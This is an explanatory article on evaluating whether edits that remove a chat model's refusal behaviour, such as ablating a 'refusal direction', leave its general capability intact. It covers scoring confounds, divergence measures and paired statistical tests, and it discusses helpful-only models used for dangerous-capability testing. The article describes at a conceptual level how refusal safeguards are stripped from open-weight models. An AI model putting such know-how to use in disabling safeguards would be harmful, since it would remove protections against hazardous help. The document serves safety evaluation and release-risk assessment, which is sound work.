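# Testing whether removing a refusal behaviour leaves a language model's general capability intact

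## What it means to say that removing refusal leaves capability intact

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by choosing one token after another. A chat model is a language model that its developer has further trained to follow instructions. Part of that training is refusal training, in which the model learns to carry out harmless requests and decline harmful ones. Anyone who has a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, can change them, and researchers sometimes do this to make a model stop refusing. They then tend to report that its general capability (its knowledge of facts and its ability in reasoning, mathematics and programming) is unchanged.

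Checking a report that capability is intact means comparing the edited model with the original. Any damage may well be small, perhaps a point or two of accuracy, and a test too weak to detect a loss of that size will usually show "no significant change" whether or not the loss is there.

### Refusal as a direction in activation space

As a language model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which successive layers read and update. This list is a vector in a space with one dimension per entry, typically thousands, and a direction in that space is a vector of length one. The component of an activation x along a direction r is the dot product r·x, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, in three dimensions, the activation (3, 1, 2) has a component of 0.6×3 + 0.8×1 + 0×2 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0).

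Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. For example, the component along one direction might track a passage's sentiment, and the component along another might track its language. Refusal may have such a direction too. The edits discussed here suppress refusal by removing one or a few directions from the activations. The number of independent directions an edit changes is its edit rank.

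The claim that edits of this kind leave capability intact goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* studied 13 open chat models and described a method that "surgically disables refusal with minimal effect on other capabilities". The evidence for "minimal effect" was a comparison of benchmark scores before and after the edit. Most scores changed little, but scores on a test of truthfulness consistently fell.

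Removing one dimension from activations that have 4,096 leaves 4,095, which makes it plausible that capability survives. Whether it does still has to be measured, because the count doesn't show how heavily the model relies on the removed dimension. Directions for different concepts also need not be perpendicular. In the three-dimensional case, a concept stored along (1, 0, 0) has a component of 0.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so removing the second direction weakens the concept. It is also unclear exactly what the edit removes. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a description of function, and allow that the direction could instead represent harm or danger, or resist any simple interpretation.

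### Three questions that reports often merge

"Removing refusal leaves capability intact" contains a claim about refusal, a claim about capability and, usually, an unstated claim about the direction the researcher chose, each of which needs its own measurement.

A damaged model can look like a successful edit even on a test of whether refusal fell. One common measure searches each answer for stock phrases of apology or refusal. A model that the edit had reduced to producing nonsense would write no such phrases and would count as fully compliant. Arditi and colleagues note that this matching does not show whether an answer is coherent, and they also measured whether the answer is harmful.

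Capability is "intact" if accuracy changes by no more than a stated margin, measured in percentage points. The researcher has to declare this margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, whatever change the experiment found could be described as "unchanged".

Refusal also affects capability scores. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers studied the company's open-weight model gpt-oss (a model whose weights anyone can download). The refusing version scored 0.0 on one long-form biology test because it declined to answer. A version that does not refuse appears much more capable by comparison, even though it has only begun to answer. This apparent gain can hide a real loss, because an edited model may answer more items than the original, answer each somewhat worse, and still get a higher total score.

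*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, separately measures a model's knowledge, its resistance to harmful requests and the harmfulness of its answers. A model may know hazardous facts but refuse to give them, so its knowledge alone would overstate the risk. It may also refuse most requests but give usable help on the rest, so its refusal rate alone would understate the risk. The three measures also have different units, so adding them into one score would be meaningless.

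The remaining question is whether either effect is specific to the chosen direction. Every edit disturbs the model to some degree, and the dose is the strength of that disturbance, whatever direction it acts on. If an edit along a random direction at the same dose lowers accuracy as much as the refusal edit does, the loss comes from disturbing the model rather than from the choice of direction. If the random edit leaves accuracy unchanged and the refusal edit lowers it by three points, the refusal direction probably carries something that the model needs for the tasks. Likewise, if a random edit also made the model stop refusing, there would be no reason to single out the chosen direction as the refusal direction.

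Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, measured all three separately in an experiment that tried to increase refusal rather than remove it. In three models that take both images and text, they shifted the activations along a direction meant to make the models refuse more often when a picture did not contain the answer to a question. Refusal rose in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points.

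To test capability, Suresh and colleagues scored each model with and without the intervention on the same 650 items from MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images from many academic subjects. Accuracy changed by −0.46 points in one model (95% confidence interval −1.38 to +0.46) and by +0.31 in each of the other two. That interval lies wholly inside a margin of two points but partly outside a margin of one, so the conclusion depends on the margin chosen. They claim only that they detected no degradation, and state that their checks do not establish that capability is exactly preserved.

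To test whether the effect was specific to the chosen direction, they compared it with one random direction of matched size and one direction built from examples with shuffled labels. The chosen direction raised refusal by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than these controls did. They ran each control with a single seed, under two of the seven prompt conditions, and they warn that this does not amount to a null distribution, the range of results that many such controls would give. The control results cover only refusal, so it is unclear whether the changes in MMMU accuracy had anything to do with the chosen direction, though those changes were small.

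### Who needs the answer

Interpretability researchers, who study what a model's internal activations represent, call an edit "surgical" when it removes refusal and leaves other functions alone. This specificity matters most to them, and stable scores aren't enough to establish it. If removing almost any single direction at the same strength doesn't lower accuracy, then intact capability shows only that the model tolerates small edits, and is poor evidence that anyone has isolated refusal.

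Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities often use a version of the model that does not refuse, because they cannot measure what a model can do if it refuses the task. If that version is weaker than the released model, they will understate the risk. The AI company Anthropic calls such a version "helpful-only". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes using an earlier helpful-only version for expert red teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help) and for several automated tests on chemical and biological risk. According to a footnote, the company did not directly compare this version's performance with the final model's, and expected the relevant capabilities to be "broadly similar".

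Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives some reason to test that expectation. Anthropic again used an earlier helpful-only version where tests were "prone to refusal-based underperformance", and found that it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Red teamers found scaling errors, figures that turned out to be guesses and a shortage of new ideas. The final model had some of the same faults, but the company thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. It does not think the occasional refusals and underperformance significantly affect its conclusions.

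The inference from a substitute model to the released model may be right, but the margin for error is sometimes small. On one automated task, Anthropic reports a score of 0.81 and treats anything above 0.80 as notable, so a loss of 0.02 would move such a result below the threshold. A helpful-only version does differ from an edited model, because it comes out of the developer's own training process. In these two cases it was also an earlier snapshot, so two differences from the final model are mixed together. But both kinds of substitute require the same inference about the released model, and that inference can fail in the same way.

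Outside researchers usually have no access to a version of the model without refusals, and some infer its capability from the released model's performance. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes a test of released models on multiple-choice chemistry questions that they almost never refuse, and treats the scores as a lower bound on what the models could do before the developer added safety measures. The bound holds only if those measures did not improve performance on such questions.

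People who judge the risk of releasing open weights also need to know whether removing refusal leaves capability intact, because they cannot count on refusals surviving the release. Wallace and colleagues note that earlier open-weight releases estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, even though a determined attacker can train the refusals away. They therefore built versions of gpt-oss that did not refuse, and reported that they could do this while maintaining capability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Refusal training would offer some protection even after release if every known way of removing refusal seriously damaged the model, but if removal does no damage, a decision about release has to rest on the model's full capability.

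Small losses of capability also matter. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, versions of gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues had also trained further on biology scored on average about 3 to 5 points higher than a competing open model. Results like this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. An unnoticed loss of three points would be as large as some of these differences.

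### The parts of an experiment, in a small example

An item is one scored question or task, and a suite is the set of items used in an evaluation. An arm is one condition of the experiment. The constructed example below has a suite of 200 items and three arms: the original model, the edited model, and a control model edited along a random direction. The experimenter made the refusal edit three times, each from a different random sample of examples.

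| Arm | Items right (of 200) | Accuracy | Difference from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 140 | 70.0% | |
| Edited model, first run | 136 | 68.0% | −2.0 points |
| Edited model, second run | 141 | 70.5% | +0.5 points |
| Edited model, third run | 134 | 67.0% | −3.0 points |
| Random-direction control | 137 | 68.5% | −1.5 points |

The last column is the net difference, the arm's accuracy minus the original model's. A researcher might report a loss of two points from the first run alone, or no loss from the second alone. The three results span 3.5 points from lowest to highest. This is run-to-run variation, which appears when someone repeats the whole edit with another random seed or sample. It is separate from the uncertainty due to having only 200 items, and adding items will not remove it.

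The random-direction arm is a null control. It uses a randomly drawn direction, which should have no special connection to refusal, so any effect specific to the refusal direction should be absent. The control lost 1.5 points, the same as the average loss over the three runs of the real edit. These figures therefore give no reason to attribute the loss to the refusal direction in particular. They do not rule that out either, because the control used only one random direction, and another might have produced no loss or a loss of four points.

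### The order of work

An evaluator first needs tasks where ability determines the score and where a refusal or a badly formatted answer cannot be mistaken for inability. Both models then answer the same items, and the evaluator records the result for each item as well as the totals. In the first run above, a net loss of four items could mean that the edited model lost four and gained none, or that it lost 24 and gained 20. Suresh and colleagues found a case like the second when they added an instruction to one model's prompt. Its refusal rate fell by only 1.6 points, but 6.3% of responses changed from answers to refusals and 7.9% changed from refusals to answers.

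Pairing comes before the item count because the number of items needed for a given margin depends on how often the two models disagree. Once the suite is large enough to detect a loss of the size that matters, the control edits are tested on the same items as the real edit. The number of arms comes last and depends on the claim. An original model, an edited model and a single control are enough to estimate a net difference and roughly check it. Claiming that damage begins above a certain dose, that it grows with edit rank, or that one method does less harm than another requires many more arms, each with its own repeated runs.

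## Choosing tasks and scoring them so that refusals and formatting do not pass for ability

An edit can damage one ability and spare the rest, so a test suite needs items for every ability the claim covers. A claim about general capability covers at least knowledge, multi-step reasoning, following instructions, writing code and producing long answers. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared edited models with their originals on five public benchmarks ("abliteration" is a common name for edits that remove refusal).

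| Benchmark | What the items ask for | Items | Longest answer allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in academic subjects | 1,000 | 2,048 tokens |
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | 500 | 512 tokens |
| IFEval | Obeying explicit instructions | 541 | 1,280 tokens |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 164 | 1,024 tokens |
| MBPP | Short programming tasks | 500 | 1,024 tokens |

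One of the edited models lost 53.0 points on HumanEval, 33.6 on MBPP and about 10 on each of MMLU-Pro and IFEval. These four losses account for nearly all of its 21.4-point average loss over the five benchmarks, so its score on the fifth, GSM8K, moved by less than a point. Testing only on GSM8K, which covers school mathematics, would not have revealed the other losses.

This suite lacks tasks with long answers, where small errors accumulate and can expose damage that is hard to see in short answers. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and an edit lowers this to 98%. If one wrong step ruins the answer and errors are independent, success on a five-step task falls from 95% to 90%, but success on a 50-step task falls from 61% to 36%.

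Items that both models always pass or always fail cannot show a difference between them. Suppose both models always pass 400 of 500 items. A loss of 10 percentage points on the other 100 then lowers the suite score by only two points. Guessing also makes damage look smaller. A model that has lost the answer to a four-option question still picks the right letter about a quarter of the time, so an edit that erased 8% of the answers would lower the score by only about six points.

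It helps to include questions of varied difficulty. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, built a test of 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers, from well-known facts to very obscure ones, so that most models will know some tiers and fail others. The questions ask for facts such as founding years, which a model must have stored because it cannot work them out by reasoning. A researcher can also choose items of middling difficulty from a trial run of the original model, but must then run the original again for the comparison. If the suite keeps only items that the original got right in the trial, and reuses those answers, the edited model cannot score higher than the original.

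### Separating refusals from wrong answers

Most scoring programs give a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of when models should decline to answer from a supplied text, defines answer accuracy this way and reports the refusal rate separately. This is a sensible measure of how often a user gets a correct answer, but it is not a valid way to compare ability before and after an edit meant to remove refusals.

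If a model refuses a share q of the items and answers a share p of the rest correctly, its score is (1 − q) × p. With q at 10% and p at 70%, the score is 63%. An edit that removes every refusal without changing p raises the score to 70%, and one that also lowers p to 65% still produces an apparent gain of two points. Li warns that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge in heavily safety-trained models, and treats such models' scores as lower bounds.

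The remedy is to label each response correct, wrong, refused or unparseable, and to report accuracy both on all items and on the items that neither model refused. A response is unparseable if the scoring program cannot extract an answer from it. In the constructed example below, the edited model answers 22 of the 24 items that the original refused and gets 12 right.

| | Original model | Edited model |
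|---|---|---|
| Correct | 130 | 136 |
| Wrong | 44 | 58 |
| Refused | 24 | 2 |
| Unparseable | 2 | 4 |
| Accuracy on all 200 items | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy on the 176 items neither refused | 73.9% | 70.5% |

The edited model scores 3.0 points higher than the original across all items but 3.4 points lower on the items neither model refused. Both figures are correct, because the overall gain combines 12 new correct answers on items the original refused with a loss of six correct answers on other items.

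The second figure is closer to a measure of ability, but it has a selection bias because which items count depends on how the models respond. Refusals cluster in subjects such as biology and computer security, so those subjects drop out of the comparison. The figure could then understate the harm from the edit, which may be greatest in those subjects because the removed direction might represent danger as well as refusal, a possibility Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. If the edit barely affects the refused items, the figure could overstate the harm instead.

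In the example, the original model might have answered anywhere from none to all of its 24 refused items correctly, and the edited model anywhere from none to both of its two. Leaving unparseable responses aside, the true change in ability on the full suite is therefore between a loss of 9.0 points and a gain of 4.0. That range is too wide to be much use, so it is better to build the main suite from items that the original almost never refuses. Someone comparing several edited models also needs a single set of items that none of them refused, because otherwise each comparison uses a different set.

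All of this assumes that the labels are right. Searching for stock refusal phrases takes little compute, but its errors may differ between the two models, in which case they don't cancel when the models are compared. Young compared phrase matching with an automatic judge (a second model that classifies responses) on prompts that ask for harmful help. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the edited ones. The edited models often added warnings late in a long answer. Phrase matching counted these answers as refusals, but the judge did not. No human checked the labels, so it's unclear which method was more accurate.

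Two automatic judges tend to agree better with each other. Kappa was 0.82 on Young's edited models, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found 0.847 between judges from different developers on whether models had refused harmless requests. But judges can share a mistake. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of prompts written in code, found that its refusal judge had been counting responses that only echoed the prompt as refusals. It helps to have a person read a sample of each model's responses without knowing which model wrote them. The scoring rules also need to settle mixed cases in advance. For a capability test, a correct answer with a warning attached should probably count as correct.

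### What a required letter does to refusal

Models rarely refuse multiple-choice questions, so these questions seem to avoid the whole problem. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studied why models rarely refuse them. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have about eight billion parameters each, on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

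The researchers put each question to the models in two forms. The multiple-choice form listed the options and told the model to output only a letter. For the open-ended form, they removed the options and reworded questions that depended on them. They asked Llama each open-ended question 10 times and Qwen eight times, sampling tokens with some randomness, so they could sort questions by how often a model refused them.

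Both models almost never refused multiple-choice questions, even those that Llama usually refused in open-ended form. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused. So the open-ended refusals hid knowledge that the multiple-choice form could measure.

The researchers then tested the parts of the prompt separately. They took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but got right as multiple choice, and measured the probability that its response would begin with "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. With the options listed but no instruction to give only a letter, this probability was about 0.5. Adding the instruction reduced it to about 0.05, whether the instruction was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or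 in the user's message. The instruction also raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75, but that figure is weak evidence of general ability because the researchers had picked questions that Llama got right. When they instead added a sentence that only described the task as multiple choice, the probability of "I" was between 0.34 and 0.52.

A multiple-choice suite that firmly instructs the model to give a letter can measure what the original model knows about subjects it would otherwise refuse to discuss. This can recover some of the items that drop out of the comparison above. Both models must receive the same instruction. If the wording is loose, the original model can start refusing again, which reintroduces the confound.

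A drawback of the multiple-choice format is that it may test the edited model where the edit has the least effect. Removing an activation's component along a direction changes the activation by a fraction of its length equal to the cosine of the angle between the two. On questions that Llama usually refused, Epifantsev and colleagues measured cosines of about 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. By that measure, removing the direction would change the open-ended activations about three times as much. They also found that removing it left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged.

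An edited model that keeps its WMDP score may therefore still write worse answers to the same questions, and only open-ended items can show whether it does. The argument is weaker for ordinary harmless questions, where the cosine was only about 0.03. The evidence also comes mostly from Llama, since the pattern in Qwen's activations was much weaker, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds in larger models.

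### When formatting looks like inability

Open-ended answers pose a different problem, because a program has to find the answer in the text before marking it. Singh (2026) encountered this in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, a study of models compressed to use less memory. The evaluation software had two rules for extracting the final number from a GSM8K response. The stricter rule rejected numbers with a dollar sign in front, which the small model being tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B, often wrote.

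The strict extraction rule rejected 617 of 1,000 responses, but a different extraction program marked 336 of those as correct. Changing the extraction rule raised the model's reported accuracy on the same responses from 0.232 to 0.566. In a second check on 200 items, accuracy was 0.575 under the lenient rule and 0.120 under the strict one. The two rules disagreed on 91 items, all of which the lenient rule marked correct and the strict rule marked wrong.

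Other settings had smaller effects, but these still exceeded the one or two points that a claim of intact capability often depends on. When Singh turned off the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins, accuracy fell by 10.0 points on GSM8K and rose by 4.5 points on 400 items from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. This was an exploratory study of one small model, so the effects may differ in size on other models, but the original and edited models surely still need to run under identical settings.

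Testing both models with identical settings isn't always enough, because the edit may change how a model formats its answers. In a made-up example, both models solve 60% of the problems, but the original puts a dollar sign in 10% of its correct answers and the edited model does so in 30%. A strict scoring rule that rejects answers with dollar signs would give them 54% and 42%. A researcher would then report a 12-point loss, although only the formatting had changed. If the edit had made dollar signs rarer, the same rule would have produced a false gain.

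A difference between arms in the number of unparseable responses is the simplest warning that formatting is affecting the scores. The evaluator can then rescore the stored responses under a second rule and read by hand those on which the two rules disagree. A more lenient rule isn't necessarily better, since it may give credit for a number that the response mentions in passing. Length limits can also affect the scores. If an edited model writes longer solutions than the original, more of them will be cut off before the final number, and it would be wrong to count these as failures at arithmetic.

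Instruction following is an exception. When an item asks for a particular format, producing that format is the ability under test, so a malformed answer is wrong.

### Perplexity and divergence as cheap substitutes

Running a full suite takes time, and some researchers report a cheaper number that needs no marking. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a fixed text. If the model gives the text's n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

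perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 6 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

Divergence compares the edited model's probabilities with the original's. First-token divergence looks only at the first token of the response. For each prompt it adds up, over every possible token,

p_edited × log(p_edited / p_original),

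and then takes the average over prompts. If the original gives two possible openings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the edited model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. It is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The formula gives a different value if the models change places, so a report should state which way round it is.

Teacher-forced divergence covers the whole answer. The original model writes a response, and both models then assign a probability to each token in it, given the tokens before it. They are "teacher-forced" because they are fed this response instead of continuing from their own tokens. The divergence is the average of log p_original − log p_edited over all the tokens. Raising e to this number gives the edited model's perplexity on the original's answers divided by the original's own. Across the 42 edited models in Young's main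 set, the divergence ranged from 0.004 to 0.279, which means perplexity was between 0.4% and 32% higher than the original's.

Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, measured perplexity instead of accuracy on 1,000 texts each from GSM8K and MBPP, arguing that accuracy is too coarse to detect slight damage. Perplexity can detect a shift too small to change any final answer, but it measures how well a model predicts the benchmark's wording, and a model can solve a problem in different words. In one of Cristofano's models, perplexity on the mathematics texts fell from 16.87 to 16.10 after the edit, which is not enough to conclude that the edit improved the model's mathematics.

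Measures that take little compute can also disagree with each other. Under one kind of edit, Cristofano's four-billion-parameter model had a first-token divergence of 2.088, compared with 0.622 for the two-billion-parameter model. But perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about 7% in the larger model and 22% in the smaller one. The two measures therefore rank the damage in opposite orders, and there are no accuracy scores to show which ranking is right. Cristofano accepts that such measures do not replace a full evaluation of behaviour.

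Young measured both divergences and benchmark scores for 56 edited models, and so could check whether divergence tracks changes in capability. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings, with 0 for no relation and −1 for exactly opposite orders. The correlation between first-token divergence and the change in average capability was −0.03 (95% interval −0.29 to +0.24). The correlation for teacher-forced divergence was −0.48 (−0.66 to −0.24), so models that had moved further from their originals over a whole answer tended to lose more capability.

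The failure of first-token divergence makes sense, because a refusal usually shows in the opening of a response, while a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem may well start with the same word. However, Young selected the models under a limit of 0.1 on first-token divergence. A relation that holds over a wide range can vanish in a narrow one, so a divergence of 2 may still be a sign of trouble. But people cite low values as evidence that capability is intact, and the two largest losses occurred within the limit. Among models with low values, first-token divergence gave no useful guide to which had lost more.

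The correlation of −0.48 makes teacher-forced divergence useful for screening. Someone with 50 candidate edits could discard those with the highest divergence and run the full suite on the rest. Divergence can't replace the suite, because the squared correlation is only 0.23, which leaves about three quarters of the variation in the models' ranks unexplained. A rank correlation also doesn't convert divergence into points of accuracy, so it can't show that a particular model's loss is smaller than a given margin. And the 56 models came from only ten originals, so they provide less evidence than 56 independent models would.

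Divergence also counts every change, including the intended one. Young measured the teacher-forced version on the original models' answers to 350 harmless prompts. Many of these prompts were worded to look harmful, and the original models refused some of them. An edited model that no longer refuses will give those refusals a low probability, which raises its divergence without any loss of ability. Measuring divergence only on prompts that the original model answered would avoid this.

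### Keeping the test items out of the edit

None of these scores can be trusted if the researcher used the same items to choose the edit. A researcher might try 20 edits, each of which truly lowers accuracy by three points, and keep the one that scores best on the suite. If the scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of about two points, the best score will on average be 3.7 points too high, so the chosen edit will appear to have raised accuracy slightly. These figures are invented, but the bias arises whenever someone picks the best of several noisy results and reports that same result.

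The evaluator therefore needs separate sets of items for building the edit, choosing among versions of it, and testing the chosen version. Young drew up the final refusal set before generating any responses to it, then checked it against the dataset used in the search. Of 972 harmful prompts, 36 matched a prompt in that dataset exactly and eight matched approximately. Young reported results with and without these 44 prompts, and two comparisons of refusal rates were no longer significant without them. Capability suites need the same check, including for near-copies, because public benchmarks contain material taken from one another.

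The rule applies to measures as well as items. Young's procedure chose edits partly for their low first-token divergence, so a low value in the chosen model results from the selection and adds little evidence that the model is undamaged. The rule also applies to whole abilities. Cristofano designed the edit to spare mathematics and coding, among other things, and then tested it on mathematics and code. Even if the design and test sets share no items, those results are little evidence about abilities the edit was not designed to protect, so a suite should include some of them.

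## Comparing the two models item by item

When two models have answered the same items, the results fit into a table of four counts. The made-up example below has 200 items, and neither model refused any.

| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 140 | 14 |
| Original model wrong | 8 | 38 |

The original got 154 items right (77%) and the edited model got 148 (74%). The 178 items on which they agree add the same amount to both scores, so the gap comes entirely from the 22 discordant items, which one model got right and the other got wrong. If n is the number of items, b the number that only the original got right and c the number that only the edited model got right, then

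net difference = (c − b) / n = (8 − 14) / 200 = −3.0 percentage points

churn = (b + c) / n = (14 + 8) / 200 = 11%.

Churn is the share of items that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. If the models score 77% and 74%, churn could be anywhere from 3% to 49%.

### The standard error of the difference

The 200 items are a sample of the questions the evaluator could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different result. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that without this assumption the gap on these items is a fixed quantity and there is nothing to test. The standard error is the typical size of the error caused by sampling.

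To derive it, give each item a value d, which is +1 if only the edited model got it right, −1 if only the original did, and 0 if they agree. The net difference is the average of d. The square of d is 1 on every discordant item and 0 elsewhere, so its average is (b + c)/n. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

variance of d = (b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)².

The variance of an average over n independent items is this figure divided by n. Taking the square root gives

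paired standard error = √((b + c) − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In the example, the standard error is √(22 − 36/200)/200, or 2.3 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same formula for any two models that answer the same questions, apart from a divisor that hardly matters at this sample size. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −7.6 to +1.6 points.

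The interval includes both zero loss and a loss of seven points, so these results show neither that capability was damaged nor that it was preserved. Showing that capability is intact requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out changes larger than the margin.

An evaluator who ignored the pairing would combine the standard errors of the two accuracies and get a standard error of 4.3 points for the difference, with an interval from −11.4 to +5.4. That would be correct if the two models' successes were independent, in which case both would be right on about 0.77 × 0.74 × 200 = 114 items and they would disagree on 74. But an edited model is a slightly changed copy of the original, so it usually fails on the same items. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 3.4 times as many items to reach the same precision. The reduction in items is smaller for less closely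 related models, with a median factor of 2.15 over the 40 leaderboard comparisons that Kotawala examined.

### McNemar's test

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the edit had made no difference. One way to calculate it is to swap the labels "original" and "edited" on individual items. If the edit made no difference, swapping them on any item would leave the results just as likely. A swap has no effect on an item where the models agree, but it moves a discordant item from b to c or from c to b. Under that assumption, each of the 22 discordant items was therefore equally likely to fall in b or c.

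The 22 items can be split between the two models in 2²², or 4,194,304, equally likely ways. In 600,370 of them the edited model wins eight items or fewer, and in another 600,370 the original does. Together these are 28.6% of the total, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.29. This is the exact McNemar test, and *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses the same form of it to compare models on engineering questions.

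Quinn McNemar's original 1947 version of the test was an approximation. It compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with the chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value of 0.20 in the example. The approximate and exact p-values converge as the number of discordant items grows, but they can still fall on opposite sides of a threshold such as 0.05. Kotawala found a pair of models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 items, for which the approximation gave 0.049 and the exact test 0.054. Choosing the exact version in advance is safest.

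The test uses only the discordant items, which exactly one of the two models answers correctly, so the same net difference can be strong or weak evidence depending on how many discordant items there are. The three rows below are constructed examples, all with accuracies of 77% and 74%.

| Lost (b) | Gained (c) | Churn | Paired standard error | 95% interval | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
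| 6 | 0 | 3% | 1.2 points | −5.4 to −0.6 | 0.03 |
| 14 | 8 | 11% | 2.3 points | −7.6 to +1.6 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 34 | 37% | 4.3 points | −11.4 to +5.4 | 0.56 |

Conversely, a much larger gap can give almost the same p-value. *PriorProof* (2026), which measures how novel the technique in a mathematical proof is, compared its measure with a language model on 76 test pairs. Only the model was right on 15 pairs and only the measure was right on eight, which gave a gap of 9.2 percentage points and a p-value of 0.21.

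The exact test cannot reach significance when very few items are discordant. A split of five to none has a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared an automatic judge with human ones on at most eight recordings at a time. An unpaired method had flagged seven differences, but the exact test confirmed only two, both splits of eight to none. The study treats the other five as unresolved because the samples were too small to refute them. Likewise, if an edited model fails five items that the original passed and gains none, the non-significant result does not show that its capability is intact.

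The swap also works for tasks that give partial credit. *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluations (Chandrahas, 2026), repeatedly flips the sign of each item's score difference at random and counts how often the average is at least as extreme as the observed average. With right-or-wrong scores, this is the same as the coin-tossing argument.

The swap differs from a shuffled-label control, though the two are easy to confuse. The swap uses the stored results of two finished models to measure how large a gap chance could produce. A shuffled-label control permutes the labels on the examples used to build the edit, producing a new model that must be tested on the whole suite.

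### Testing only for a loss

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, February 2026) presents a one-sided version of the exact test. It checks whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run also makes it less accurate, which is statistically the same problem as judging an edit. The test uses the share of discordant items that the original model got right, b/(b + c), which is 14/22 in the example. The true value of this share exceeds one half exactly when the changed model is less accurate. The one-sided p-value is the probability of at least 14 heads in 22 tosses of a fair coin, about 0.14, which is half the two-sided figure.

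A one-sided test for a loss is more sensitive to a loss than a two-sided test, but a researcher has to choose it before seeing which way the scores moved. It also cannot detect a gain, which can be a sign that refusals or formatting were lowering the original model's score.

Kübler and colleagues ran several models on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first two changes to the model should not affect its ability, and the other three store or process some of its numbers with fewer bits.

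| Change | Lost (b) | Gained (c) | Churn | Net difference | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command run again | 163 | 168 | 1.31% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Different hardware | 327 | 363 | 2.73% | +0.14 points | 0.92 |
| Weights and activations in 8 bits | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.71% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| Attention in 8 bits | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.03% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.63% | −1.73 points | below 0.00001 |

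The two 8-bit versions have almost the same churn, but only one lost accuracy. In the other, the gains and losses balance. An evaluator therefore needs to know both the number and the direction of the changes to tell whether the model was damaged. Kübler and colleagues compare their test with two rules of thumb from earlier work, which treat a drop of more than two points or a churn of at least 5% as a sign of degradation. The first rule would have missed the 0.79-point loss, and the second would have flagged the version with no detectable loss.

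With thousands of items, the test can also detect losses that may be too small to matter. In a 70-billion-parameter model, 8-bit attention lowered the score by 0.29 points on 20,282 items (p = 0.025). The 95% interval for that loss runs from just above zero to 0.6 points. Someone who had set one point in advance as the largest acceptable loss could report a statistically significant loss and still call capability intact.

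Pooling the six benchmarks can hide a loss confined to one of them. When only the weights were in 8 bits, the smaller Llama lost 17 items on GPQA and gained four, but over the whole suite it lost 577 and gained 549, for a pooled p-value of 0.21. Kübler and colleagues therefore add a test that compares the most extreme loss on any one benchmark with the most extreme loss in simulated coin tosses for all six. For this model, it gave a p-value of 0.014. The test would suit an edit like the one Young found, which damaged programming badly but barely affected school mathematics.

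They add a third test, which combines the benchmarks' separate p-values, and count a model as degraded if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. That rule could produce false alarms in up to 15% of comparisons where no capability was lost. They made 17 comparisons, so the GPQA result could easily be a false alarm. An evaluator who plans to test each ability separately should decide beforehand how to correct for the number of tests.

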